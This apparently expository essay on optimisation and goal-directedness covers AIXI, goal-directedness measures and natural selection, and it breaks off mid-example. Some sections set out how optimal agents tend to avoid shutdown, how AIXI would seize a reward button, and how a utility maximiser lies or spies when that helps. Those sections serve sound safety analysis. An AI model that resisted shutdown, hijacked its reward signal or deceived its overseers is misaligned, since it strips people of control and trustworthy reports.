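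In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan worries that people might unknowingly train a neural network that does its own optimisation. He wants a definition that would let him check for this by examining the algorithm before anyone runs it. Definitions based on effects can't help with that, and he thinks they also give wrong answers.

Filan attacks a definition that counts a system as optimising a quantity when the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Water stays in a bottle far more reliably with a cap on, so the cap would count as optimising the amount of water in the bottle. Filan admits that Yudkowsky's test avoids this result, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap. His other example is harder to dismiss. If his liver stopped working, he would die and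 his bank balance would fall. It is hard to imagine anything else the liver could do that would leave him richer, and livers are too complicated for a short mechanical description. Yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance.

Flint gives a good reason not to count a bottle cap as an optimiser. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and if a molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. A commenter on Filan's post made a similar point by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on the bottle in conditions where an ordinary cap would come off.

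Flint says that the optimising system in the liver example is the person together with the whole economy, and that asking whether the liver is "the" optimiser is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. This avoids the absurd conclusion but creates a problem for the endpoint view, because if only whole systems optimise, we can't assume that a part of one, such as an agent acting in the world, has an endpoint of its own.

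Filan thinks a better definition should refer to the internal details of the algorithm. For example, he counts gradient ascent as optimisation because he can tell that each step improves its objective a little. In a later review of the post, he wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had developed such a definition. If he is right that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works, two systems could have the same effects in every situation even though only one is an agent. The endpoint view would give both the same terminal value.

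### Any behaviour fits some utility function

In a comment on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson raised the more general difficulty that we might explain any behaviour as the optimisation of some preferences unless we narrow down which preferences are plausible. He added that, oddly, this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, developed the point in 2018 in response to the argument that advanced AI systems will look like expected-utility maximisers because any other pattern of choice wastes resources. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises his answer as saying that, whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) gives the example of a creature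 that twitches on the ground, whose utility function might return 1 for whatever it actually does. So a creature can be described as a utility maximiser without being goal-directed. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) found Shah broadly correct. Even Ronny Fernandez's critical *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound, but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

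The endpoint view would be empty if every such function counted as an endpoint, because everything would have a terminal value and always reach it. Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that we should believe a process has preferences only when that belief lets us predict something in advance, or at least makes some outcomes more surprising than others. He added that most things we usefully describe as optimisers have preferences that stay stable for longer than we watch them, and that similar things, such as different people, often have similar preferences.

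To see why this works with the earlier numbers, suppose the creature could have twitched in 1,024 equally likely ways. Under the function that favours the twitch it actually made, that twitch is the best possible outcome and scores the full 10 bits. But specifying that twitch also takes 10 bits, so the "goal" is no shorter than a description of the twitch itself, and it doesn't help predict the next one.

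Another solution is to limit what a utility function can refer to. Roko, commenting under *My Naturalistic Awakening*, said that a program that forever alternates between two states of a toy universe, A and B, is not a utility maximiser. Another commenter, Shane, suggested a function that gives 1 to alternation and 0 to everything else. Roko answered that he had meant functions of the state of the universe at a moment. If the function can take in whole histories, he said, then every agent trivially maximises one. With his restriction, no function that prefers A to B or B to A fits the program.

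But the restriction rules out too much. As another participant objected, a hedonistic utilitarian wouldn't value a snapshot of the universe, because pleasure takes time. Many other things that people want for their own sake, such as a friendship or a finished piece of music, also take time. The description-length test looks more promising because it allows functions of whole histories, provided they explain enough to justify the length of their description.

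However, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that simplicity is not enough to identify what a system wants if the system may be bad at getting it. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions, and asked which pairs would produce the behaviour we see. A chess player who wins every game may want to win and choose her moves well. She may instead want to lose and always choose the worst move for losing. Or she may want nothing and follow fixed rules that happen to win. All three explanations predict the same move in every position, so watching more games won't distinguish them.

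Choosing the simplest pair of planner and desire doesn't help, because the odd pairs are about as simple as the sensible one. Turning a good planner that wants to win into a perverse planner that wants to lose takes little more than two minus signs, and a player with no desires can be described by her rules alone. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need assumptions about how the system plans, which behaviour alone can't supply.

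The endpoint view avoids part of this problem. All three players steer toward winning, so on this view winning is the terminal value of each, whatever she is thinking. But the view leaves little room for people to pursue their ends badly. The brother who withholds penicillin because he thinks it causes pneumonia seems to be steering toward his sister's death. An observer could correct his belief and see whether he then gives her the penicillin, but there may be no such simple correction for someone whose planning is also faulty.

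### Measures of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formalises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Its measure is how much better we predict a system's choices by assuming that it is optimising a given utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random.

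Their main example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, and the mouse goes the right way 80% of the time. A perfect optimiser would never miss, so it would be a poor model of this mouse. For each level of success a mouse could have, they therefore construct the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids adding assumptions. They then pick whichever of these models best predicts the real mouse. Here it is the one that goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, and its advantage over a coin toss, in natural logarithms, is

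0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats (1 bit), and one that moves at random scores 0.

Yudkowsky's measure scores each result. If getting and missing the cheese are equally likely at baseline, getting it scores 1 bit and missing it scores 0, so the 80% mouse averages 0.8 bits. The random mouse averages 0.5 bits, although it isn't steering anywhere. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring the pattern of choices instead. Their measure also gives 0.69 to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function. They note that a minus sign could be added in such cases.

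They rule out the trivial utility functions by restricting which variables a utility function can depend on. If it can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, which is Shah's objection in another form. They therefore leave out the actions and use other variables, such as where the mouse ends up. The score then depends heavily on which variables they choose, and a system that pursues something nobody thought to include will look less goal-directed than it is.

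In their experiments, a simulated agent had to cross a grid of 4 by 10 squares along a cliff edge, with a wind that sometimes blew it off course. As they mixed more random moves into its behaviour, the score fell toward 0. They also made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to a row of several. This lowered the best possible agent's score for the true reward function, since success at an easy task is weaker evidence of steering. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as though only those were its goal, so the search found a narrower endpoint than the one in the reward function.

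An observer who saw only the behaviour would have made the same mistake, and could correct it only by blocking the nearest squares to see whether the agent went to another. MacDermott and colleagues' measure also requires experimenting, because calculating it involves running different policies in the environment, which nobody can do for a few billion years of evolution. The measure also doesn't, by itself, distinguish an endpoint from a waypoint.

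Later work has tried to separate what a system is trying to do from what it can do. In 2025, Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, and colleagues proposed a method that first estimates an agent's abilities in controlled tests and then compares its behaviour with the best it could do with those abilities. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), they found that goal-directedness in language models was measurably distinct from performance and generalised across tasks. The method helps to distinguish a weak agent that is pursuing a goal from a capable one that isn't, but the observer still has to specify the goal.

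Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one example, they remove the cheese from the mouse's grid, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that their score is 0 for a goal the system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviour is equally directed at the missing cheese. This objection seems weak, because it is reasonable for all behaviour to score 0 when nothing the mouse does makes a difference.

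Their more serious objection is that the same behaviour can fit goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. We can replace the cheese with something else and watch what the mouse does, but each experiment leaves further distinctions untested, and the grid experiments show that the best-fitting goal can be too narrow. Rajcic and Søgaard add that when two mice compete, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. They conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. That is a problem for anyone who thinks a system's terminal value is a fact about the system that observers discover, though someone who regards endpoints as useful descriptions can accept it.

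*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything, can design the agent's environments, and can assume that the agent maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new situations. These conditions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents, so the researchers also probed the models' internal states for information relevant to a goal.

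In 2026, Chiappetta and Mahari proposed a test for AI systems that goes further and makes representation part of the scale. Their definition of intentionality draws on American case law and philosophical writing about intent, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The lowest level on their scale for purpose is for systems that only react and have no representation of a goal. The endpoint view would still attribute a terminal value to such a system if it reliably steered toward some outcome.

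## How AIXI chooses without subgoals

AIXI's goal is part of its definition, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter built AIXI from two existing theories. Decision theory gives the best action for an agent that knows the probability of each response from its environment. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction provides a way to predict a sequence when its source is unknown. AIXI uses Solomonoff's method to supply the probabilities that decision theory needs. Hutter assumes unlimited computing power and an environment that a computer program could simulate.

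The agent and the environment take turns. At each step the agent outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent has a lifetime of m steps, and at step k it chooses

a<sub>k</sub> = arg max<sub>aₖ</sub> Σ<sub>oₖrₖ</sub> … max<sub>aₘ</sub> Σ<sub>oₘrₘ</sub> [r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>] Σ<sub>q : q(a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

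Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, q is a program that might be generating the environment's responses, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. "Arg max" means the action that maximises the expression to its right.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each program has a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, so every extra bit of length halves the weight, and simpler environments count for more. The last sum includes only programs that would turn the agent's actions into exactly the given observations and rewards. Since the past is fixed, any program that would have produced a different past drops out, and this elimination is the only way AIXI learns.

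The square brackets contain the rewards from now until the end of the agent's life, and nothing else in the formula has any value for AIXI. To the left of the brackets, the formula alternates between maximising over actions and summing over percepts (each an observation together with a reward). The agent can choose its next action but has to average over what the environment might send back. The steps alternate because the agent sees each percept before choosing its next action.

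### A key and a box

AIXI considers infinitely many programs, but two are enough to show how it chooses. Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, and it has two steps left. In the first program, which is 3 bits long, a locked box contains food. In the second, which is 5 bits long, the box is empty. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each weight by their sum, 5/32, gives 0.8 for the full-box program and 0.2 for the empty-box program, which makes the numbers easier to read without changing which action is best.

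At either step the agent can take some crumbs, which earns a reward of 0.3. It can also fetch a key, which earns no reward, and then open the box, which earns a reward of 1 if there is food inside. Trying to open the box without the key achieves nothing.

| First action | Second action | Total if box is full | Total if box is empty | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch key | Open box | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
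| Fetch key | Take crumbs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Take crumbs | Take crumbs | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Take crumbs | Try locked box | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The formula works backwards from the last step. If the agent has the key, opening the box is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which beats 0.3 for crumbs. If it took crumbs first, its best second action is to take more, which gives 0.3. Adding the reward for the first step gives a total of 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 for fetching the key first and 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 for taking crumbs first, so AIXI fetches the key.

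AIXI does not value keys for their own sake. If the two programs were equally long, the key would be worth only 0.5, and AIXI would take the crumbs, with no subgoal of getting a key to abandon first.

A small change to the example shows why the formula alternates between maximising and averaging. Suppose the key is brass if the box is full and iron if it is empty. The agent can fetch the key, look at it, and open the box only if the key is brass. This plan has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, which is higher than that of any fixed pair of actions. The agent gains from learning which program is right, although its formula has no term for knowledge either.

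### Whether the key's 0.8 is an instrumental value

The 0.8 for having the key looks very much like an instrumental value. It comes entirely from a reward the agent expects later, and it falls when the agent's beliefs about the box change. Hutter describes AIXI as the Bellman equation with Solomonoff's probabilities in place of the unknown true ones. If the value of sitting in the car on the way to the chocolate was instrumental, this one probably is too.

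But Yudkowsky's instrumental values were a shortcut, like the single figure for a cleared infection, and AIXI doesn't use such shortcuts. In its version of the Bellman equation, a "state" is the agent's complete history, so 0.8 is the value of having fetched this key at this step, after everything else that has happened. If the agent had got the same key in another way, it would have a different history, and the formula would calculate that history's value from scratch.

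As with the trip for chocolate, we can define the same choice without intermediate values, this time by comparing complete policies. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and the best policy has the highest total reward across the weighted programs. Hutter defines his ideal agent for known probabilities this way. The table above does much the same for the key and the box, giving a value only to complete plans and not to having a key.

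Both methods choose the same action in this example, so we can't tell from AIXI's behaviour which numbers it uses. AIXI is a mathematical function from histories to actions, with no inner workings beyond the method someone picks to compute it. It seems best to say that AIXI's choices imply instrumental values, which anyone can calculate, but that AIXI has no subgoals, because neither method requires it to represent the key as something to get. That is enough for the endpoint view. A machine built to work through the recursion would have the 0.8 in its memory, so it would be more natural to say that the machine had an instrumental value.

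### Instrumental actions and instrumental goals

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI agents with very different utility functions would all tend to protect themselves, preserve their utility functions and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "basic AI drives", and Bostrom later called them "instrumental goals". In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) thinks both names are wrong for an agent that maximises expected utility, because its utility function already expresses all of its drives and goals. He calls the tendencies "unintended instrumental actions" instead.

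The distinction matters because a drive could persist when it no longer served the agent's utility function, or even work against it, while the actions Hibbard describes occur only when they raise expected utility. An AI that maximises utility will lie to people or spy on them if doing so helps, and stop if it doesn't. Hibbard concludes that we could prevent such behaviour with a utility function that ranks histories without lying and spying above histories with them. Such a function exists in principle, but writing one that rules out every kind of harm we want to prevent is much harder.

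Hibbard's argument covers agents that work out every action from their utility function, which excludes the program he wrote in 1980 to play the board game Othello. The program scored positions by adding up several weighted features, and it learned the weights. It improved greatly when he added a feature for how many more moves it had available than its opponent, after which nobody in his university department could beat it. Having more moves doesn't in itself win at Othello, but the program stored a value for it and used that value in every position. Unlike AIXI, the program had an instrumental value in Yudkowsky's sense of a shortcut.

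*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of Omohundro's prediction without mentioning drives. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. They then keep the environment fixed and vary which states have which rewards.

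For example, suppose an agent can either shut down for good or go to a corridor and then settle permanently in room A or room B. It cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the rewards for shutdown, room A and room B matter. We can assign three different rewards to these states in six ways. One of the rooms gets the highest reward in four of them, so going to the corridor is optimal in those four, and shutting down is optimal in the other two.

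Their theorem generalises this by comparing two sets of long-run outcomes that an agent can reach, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one with the states relabelled. For any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards among the states make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. Since an agent that has shut down can't reach any other outcome, optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, they tend to avoid being killed by a ghost straight away, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

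The theorem has several conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action.
- The agent can see which state it is in, and its policy is optimal.
- The agent maximises average reward over an unlimited future. A related result also covers agents that discount later rewards, but it requires a stricter symmetry, in which everything the agent could do after one action has a counterpart after the other.
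- The two sets of outcomes have no states in common with the other outcomes that could be optimal.

A policy here is just a table that gives an action for each state. It doesn't have to represent any goals, so the theorem fits Hibbard's description well. If such an agent avoids shutdown, it does so because that action is optimal for its reward function, whether or not it wants to survive.

In the theorem, however, "most" means most rearrangements of rewards, not most of the reward functions that engineers are likely to choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem also doesn't apply to AIXI, which sees only observations and rewards and never has the same history twice. Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to extend to agents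 that can't see the whole state, but they leave this to future work.

### Steering toward a reward signal

AIXI receives its reward as part of its input. Hutter says that humans will eventually supply the rewards, because we want to tell the agent what is good and what is wrong. But the formula only adds up the numbers that arrive, so a reward counts the same whether a satisfied person sends it or AIXI gets it by taking control of the signal.

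Suppose a person sends the rewards in the key and box example from a control panel. The agent could spend its first step reaching the panel and its second pressing the button for a reward of 1. If this would work under both programs, the expected total reward is 1, compared with 0.8 for fetching the key, so AIXI would press the button instead.

Animals can do something similar. Hibbard describes experiments, begun by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954, in which rats could press a lever to send a current into the reward centres of their brains. The rats preferred this to food, to the point of starvation. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau formalised the problem for artificial agents. They imagined a "delusion box", a device in the environment that lets an agent alter its own observations and rewards, and asked which kinds of agent would choose to use it.

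Their framework replaces the reward with a utility function of the agent's whole history of actions and observations. Hibbard proposes going further and applying the utility function to the agent's learned model of the environment. An agent that is supposed to keep a greenhouse warm can show how the three designs differ. It has a thermometer, and a person presses a reward button whenever the greenhouse is warm enough.

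| What the agent maximises | Heating the greenhouse | Pressing the reward button | Putting the thermometer in warm water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward received | Works | Works | Works only if it fools the person |
| Warm readings in its history | Works | Does nothing | Works |
| Warmth in its model of the greenhouse | Works | Does nothing | Does nothing if the model is accurate |

An agent that computes its utility from its history has no reason to seize the reward signal, because its utility no longer comes from outside. But it can still fool itself by faking its observations. If the agent instead applies its utility function to an accurate model of its environment, it can predict that the warm water will change the reading but leave the greenhouse cold. Hibbard argues that this design avoids self-delusion. The design depends on the agent learning a good model and on its designers finding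 a procedure that identifies the greenhouse in a model they did not write.

AIXI steers the world only toward states that give it high rewards. On the endpoint view, its terminal value is the total reward it receives, even if its makers built it to heat a greenhouse. The agent with a model is closer to the usual picture of steering because its endpoint is a condition of the world outside its sensors.

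### How the universal machine changes AIXI

Hutter wrote that there are "strong arguments" that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Later work by Hutter and Jan Leike weakened this claim. The claim on LessWrong's wiki that AIXI is provably the most intelligent agent goes further than Hutter's original one.

But a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. AIXI needs a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many of these. On another machine, the full-box program might take 5 bits and the empty-box program 3. Their weights would then be 0.2 and 0.8, so fetching the key would be worth only 0.2 and AIXI would take the crumbs.

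The choice of universal Turing machine matters little for predicting a sequence, because it changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that no such bound holds for an agent that acts, because a bad choice can stop the agent from ever making the observations that would correct it.

The proof uses what Leike and Hutter call a "dogmatic prior". They pick any policy that a computer could follow, and give a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but permanently stops giving reward once it deviates. In our example, suppose half the weight goes to a program in which fetching the key leads to a reward of 0 forever. The key is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so AIXI takes the crumbs for 0.6. It receives 0.3 each time, as every program predicts, so it never learns that the program with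 the 0 reward is wrong. If the weight on such an environment is large enough, AIXI will follow the chosen policy unless it expects almost no reward from it.

This can make AIXI perform very badly. If it gets a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and the dogmatic policy gets every third bit right, AIXI will predict only a third of the bits correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about its next reward would avoid this problem, because no threat about the future can deter it.

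Two earlier results had seemed to establish that AIXI was optimal. One used Hutter and Shane Legg's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score, but only if the measure uses the same universal machine as the agent. With a different machine, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, and on some machines an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest score.

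The other result was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy and any rival, some environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. They conclude that no remaining optimality result for AIXI is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of machine.

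Their work also implies that AIXI's goal is hard to infer from its behaviour. If the agent's lifetime is finite, then for any policy there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows exactly that policy, so an observer who doesn't know the prior can't rule out any behaviour. AIXI's terminal value is easy to read in its formula, but someone who only watched it act might reasonably infer a different one.

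Thompson sampling is one way to make an agent explore more. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as though that environment were real, and then picks again. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that this method eventually does about as well as the best policy for its environment. However, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* notes that an agent can also meet this kind of long-run standard by walking into a trap, where even the best policy gets very little reward.

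Even with a well-chosen machine, nobody could run AIXI, because no algorithm can compute its choices. Leike shows that an algorithm can't even produce a series of guesses that is certain to settle eventually on AIXI's action, although it can for an action that is almost as good. Hutter designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision. Its computation time grows in proportion to t × 2<sup>l</sup>. For programs of up to 100 bits, which is very short, this is about 10<sup>30</sup> times t.

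### An agent outside its environment

AIXI also treats itself as separate from the world it acts on. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. AIXI can learn from what it sees but assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy.

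AIXI can't represent the end of its own calculations, which is a problem for the prediction that such agents will protect themselves. If someone threatened to drop an anvil on the computer running it, AIXI would still evaluate its options as if it would choose the best action at every later step. It might avoid the anvil if it had learned that such events come before low rewards. Hibbard notes that his own framework also leaves out the possibility that the agent might die, and that it is inadequate for analysing some instrumental actions.

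The most direct remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions the way it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter call this version "joint AIXI" and test it on a very simple environment, which returns each of the agent's actions, a 0 or a 1, as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the correct rewards falls toward 0. Ordinary AIXI's model doesn't have this problem.

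No computer program could generate those sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary chooses them. Joint AIXI might never act that way, so they do not know whether it would behave badly in practice. They also prove that rescaling the model's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1 lets it eventually learn to predict any deterministic environment, whatever the agent does. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance.

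They are more enthusiastic about an older design called reflective AIXI. It adds an idealised device, a "reflective oracle", that lets the agent consider environments containing agents as powerful as itself. The agent can then learn to predict its own actions. Reflective AIXI is also easier to approximate with algorithms than the original AIXI. Its main drawback is that it still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to its own design.

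Another variant, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It searches for the best action only at the next step and relies on predictions of its own behaviour after that, so it values a means according to how it expects to use it. Suppose it expects that, with the key, it would open the box only half the time and take crumbs otherwise. Fetching the key is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If it is sure that it would follow crumbs with more crumbs, that plan is still worth 0.6, so it leaves the key. AIXI would fetch the key, because it evaluates each action as if it will always choose the best actions afterwards.

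## Natural selection as an optimisation process

Natural selection occurs whenever heritable differences between organisms affect how many offspring they leave. It has no formula that specifies its goal, but Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) describes inclusive genetic fitness as evolution's "sole and absolute obsession", and many biologists say something similar in more measured terms. Gardner's *The purpose of adaptation* (2017) argues that selection makes organisms look as if their purpose were to maximise their fitness.

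Biologists attribute this goal because it helps them make predictions. They often work out what an animal would do if it were perfectly suited to its circumstances, then check whether real animals come close. Gardner points out that they couldn't identify the best option without knowing what the animal's design is for. When a prediction fails badly, the model behind it has usually left out something important about the animal. One short statement about fitness helps to predict the traits of many species, which is what Yudkowsky's description-length test requires of a goal.

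Nothing in natural selection has to represent fitness. *Thou Art Godshatter* gives the example of an animal that eats sugary food in autumn, stores the energy as fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has offspring in summer. A taste for sugar spreads because animals that had it left more offspring. Yudkowsky writes that selection "sort-of reasons consequentially", but only by depending on the actual consequences. Storing fat and surviving the winter are steps toward offspring, but neither selection nor the animal needs to represent them that way.

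### One generation of selection

Suppose an asexual population has 1,000 organisms of each of two types. Organisms of the first type leave an average of 1.1 offspring each and those of the second leave 1.0, so the next generation has 1,100 of the first type and 1,000 of the second. The first type's share has risen from 50% to 1,100/2,100, or 52.4%. Mean fitness has risen from 1.05 to 0.524 × 1.1 + 0.476 × 1.0 = 1.0524.

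| Generation | Fitter type | Other type | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 52.4% | 47.6% | 1.0524 |
| 10 | 72.2% | 27.8% | 1.0722 |
| 50 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 1.0992 |

In 1930 Ronald Fisher published a result about such changes, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Birch (2016), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, gives a version for generations that don't overlap, in which the increase in mean fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. Here each type's fitness is 0.05 away from the mean, so the variance is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the predicted increase is 0.0025/1.05 = 0.0024, which matches the table.

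A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that selection always increases a population's mean fitness. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. The increase stops when one type takes over, because the variance disappears. Two birth rates are enough to produce all of this, without any part of the population calculating a mean or comparing itself with a target.

### Why selection can't save up for later

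Selection makes a type more common only if that type is already leaving more offspring than its rivals. Suppose two mutations together would raise an organism's fitness from 1 to 1.5, but the first mutation alone lowers it to 0.9. While carriers of the first mutation are rare, their share of the population shrinks by about 10% each generation, falling to an eighth of its original size after 20 generations. The second mutation may happen to arise in one of them before they die out, but selection won't preserve the first mutation until that happens, as an agent with a plan would.

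Natural selection can favour a trait whose benefit is delayed. Fat stored in autumn helps an animal months later, but still within its lifetime, and its extra offspring inherit the taste for sugar that led it to store the fat. A mutation that helps only in combination with a second one is different, because its benefit depends on a mutation that hasn't happened yet.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested how much this matters using digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could only replicate. Of its 50 instructions, 35 had no effect. Copying sometimes changed, added or deleted an instruction. Each new program replaced a neighbour or its own parent, so the population stayed the same size. Each run lasted the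 equivalent of almost 16,000 generations of the ancestor.

A program could run faster, and so copy itself sooner, by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The two easiest doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ, and a single wrong bit meant no reward. The shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write for EQU had 19 instructions. No single mutation of the ancestor could produce even the easiest function.

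They then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried about 21.5 million different programs each, on average, compared with 12.2 million when every function earned a reward. Without rewards for the simpler functions, selection did nothing to preserve the parts from which EQU could develop.

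In the other two conditions, EQU evolved from earlier functions. Lenski and colleagues found that the first program to perform EQU in one population needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and that 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. No particular simpler function was necessary, since each was missing from the immediate parent of at least one of the 23 programs that first performed EQU. In 20 of the 23 cases, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function.

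Each simpler function persisted because it earned its own reward, not because it led to EQU. When Lenski and colleagues removed those rewards, EQU did not evolve, despite its own much larger reward. Selection favoured whatever copied itself faster, so EQU was not its endpoint. Even when all the simpler functions were rewarded, more than half of the populations never evolved EQU.

Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they rigged the experiment by choosing a function that organisms could build from simpler, useful ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. Their result shows what happens without such a series of useful steps, but not how often nature provides one.

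Not every step has to raise fitness. In one population, Lenski and colleagues traced all 111 mutational steps from the ancestor to the first program that performed EQU. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness only slightly, but two cut it by more than half. One of these two came immediately before EQU and destroyed a simpler function, and only two organisms ever had the resulting genome. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the program that performed EQU, the program lost the ability, so the harmful step had been necessary in that lineage. In two other populations, the last step before EQU was also both harmful and necessary.

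These steps happened by chance. Selection worked against the damaged program until the next mutation rescued its descendants, so selection was not pursuing a subgoal there either.

### Every future or none

AIXI and natural selection both lack subgoals, which serve as shortcuts for evaluating possible futures. AIXI doesn't need shortcuts because it evaluates every future that its programs allow, while natural selection doesn't evaluate futures at all.

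An agent like AIXI, with an accurate model and enough time, would assemble all the instructions for EQU even if it got no reward until the last was in place. Lenski and colleagues did this themselves when they wrote their 19-instruction program. But EQU never evolved in the 50 populations that were rewarded only for performing it.

Means also relate to ends differently in the two cases. AIXI fetches the key only while it expects food, whereas animals have a taste for sugar because it helped their ancestors reproduce. If sugar becomes harmful, the taste will fade only over generations, as animals that have it leave fewer offspring.

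Natural selection may not be entirely blind. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), the computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry draw a formal parallel between evolution and learning algorithms. Like evolution, a learning algorithm improves in small steps by keeping what has worked, and it can still do well on new cases. They argue that evolution can do this too, because selection changes how organisms develop, and development affects which variations mutations tend to produce.

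For example, suppose an animal's ancestors went through many periods that favoured longer legs and many that favoured shorter ones, but always needed legs of equal length. Selection could then favour a developmental process in which a single mutation can lengthen all the legs together. The next time longer legs are useful, suitable mutants will appear much sooner than if each leg varied separately.

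If this is right, the claim that selection has no foresight needs qualifying. Mutations may be random with respect to what the organism needs now, but the variations they produce can reflect what its ancestors needed. The leg example resembles a stored instrumental value, since the way of developing replaces a calculation of which changes are worth trying. But it helps only if the future resembles the past, and nothing plans toward equal legs. It is closer to a habit than a subgoal, since selection spread that way of developing because it had already been useful.

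### Fitter individuals, a less fit population

Fisher's theorem makes mean fitness look like selection's endpoint, but a simple game shows that selection can drive mean fitness down. Organisms meet in random pairs, and each starts with a fitness of 2. A cooperator gives up 1 to provide its partner with 3, and a defector gives nothing. If a fraction p of the population cooperates, then

- a cooperator's fitness is 1 + 3p,
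- a defector's fitness is 2 + 3p,
- mean fitness is 2 + 2p.

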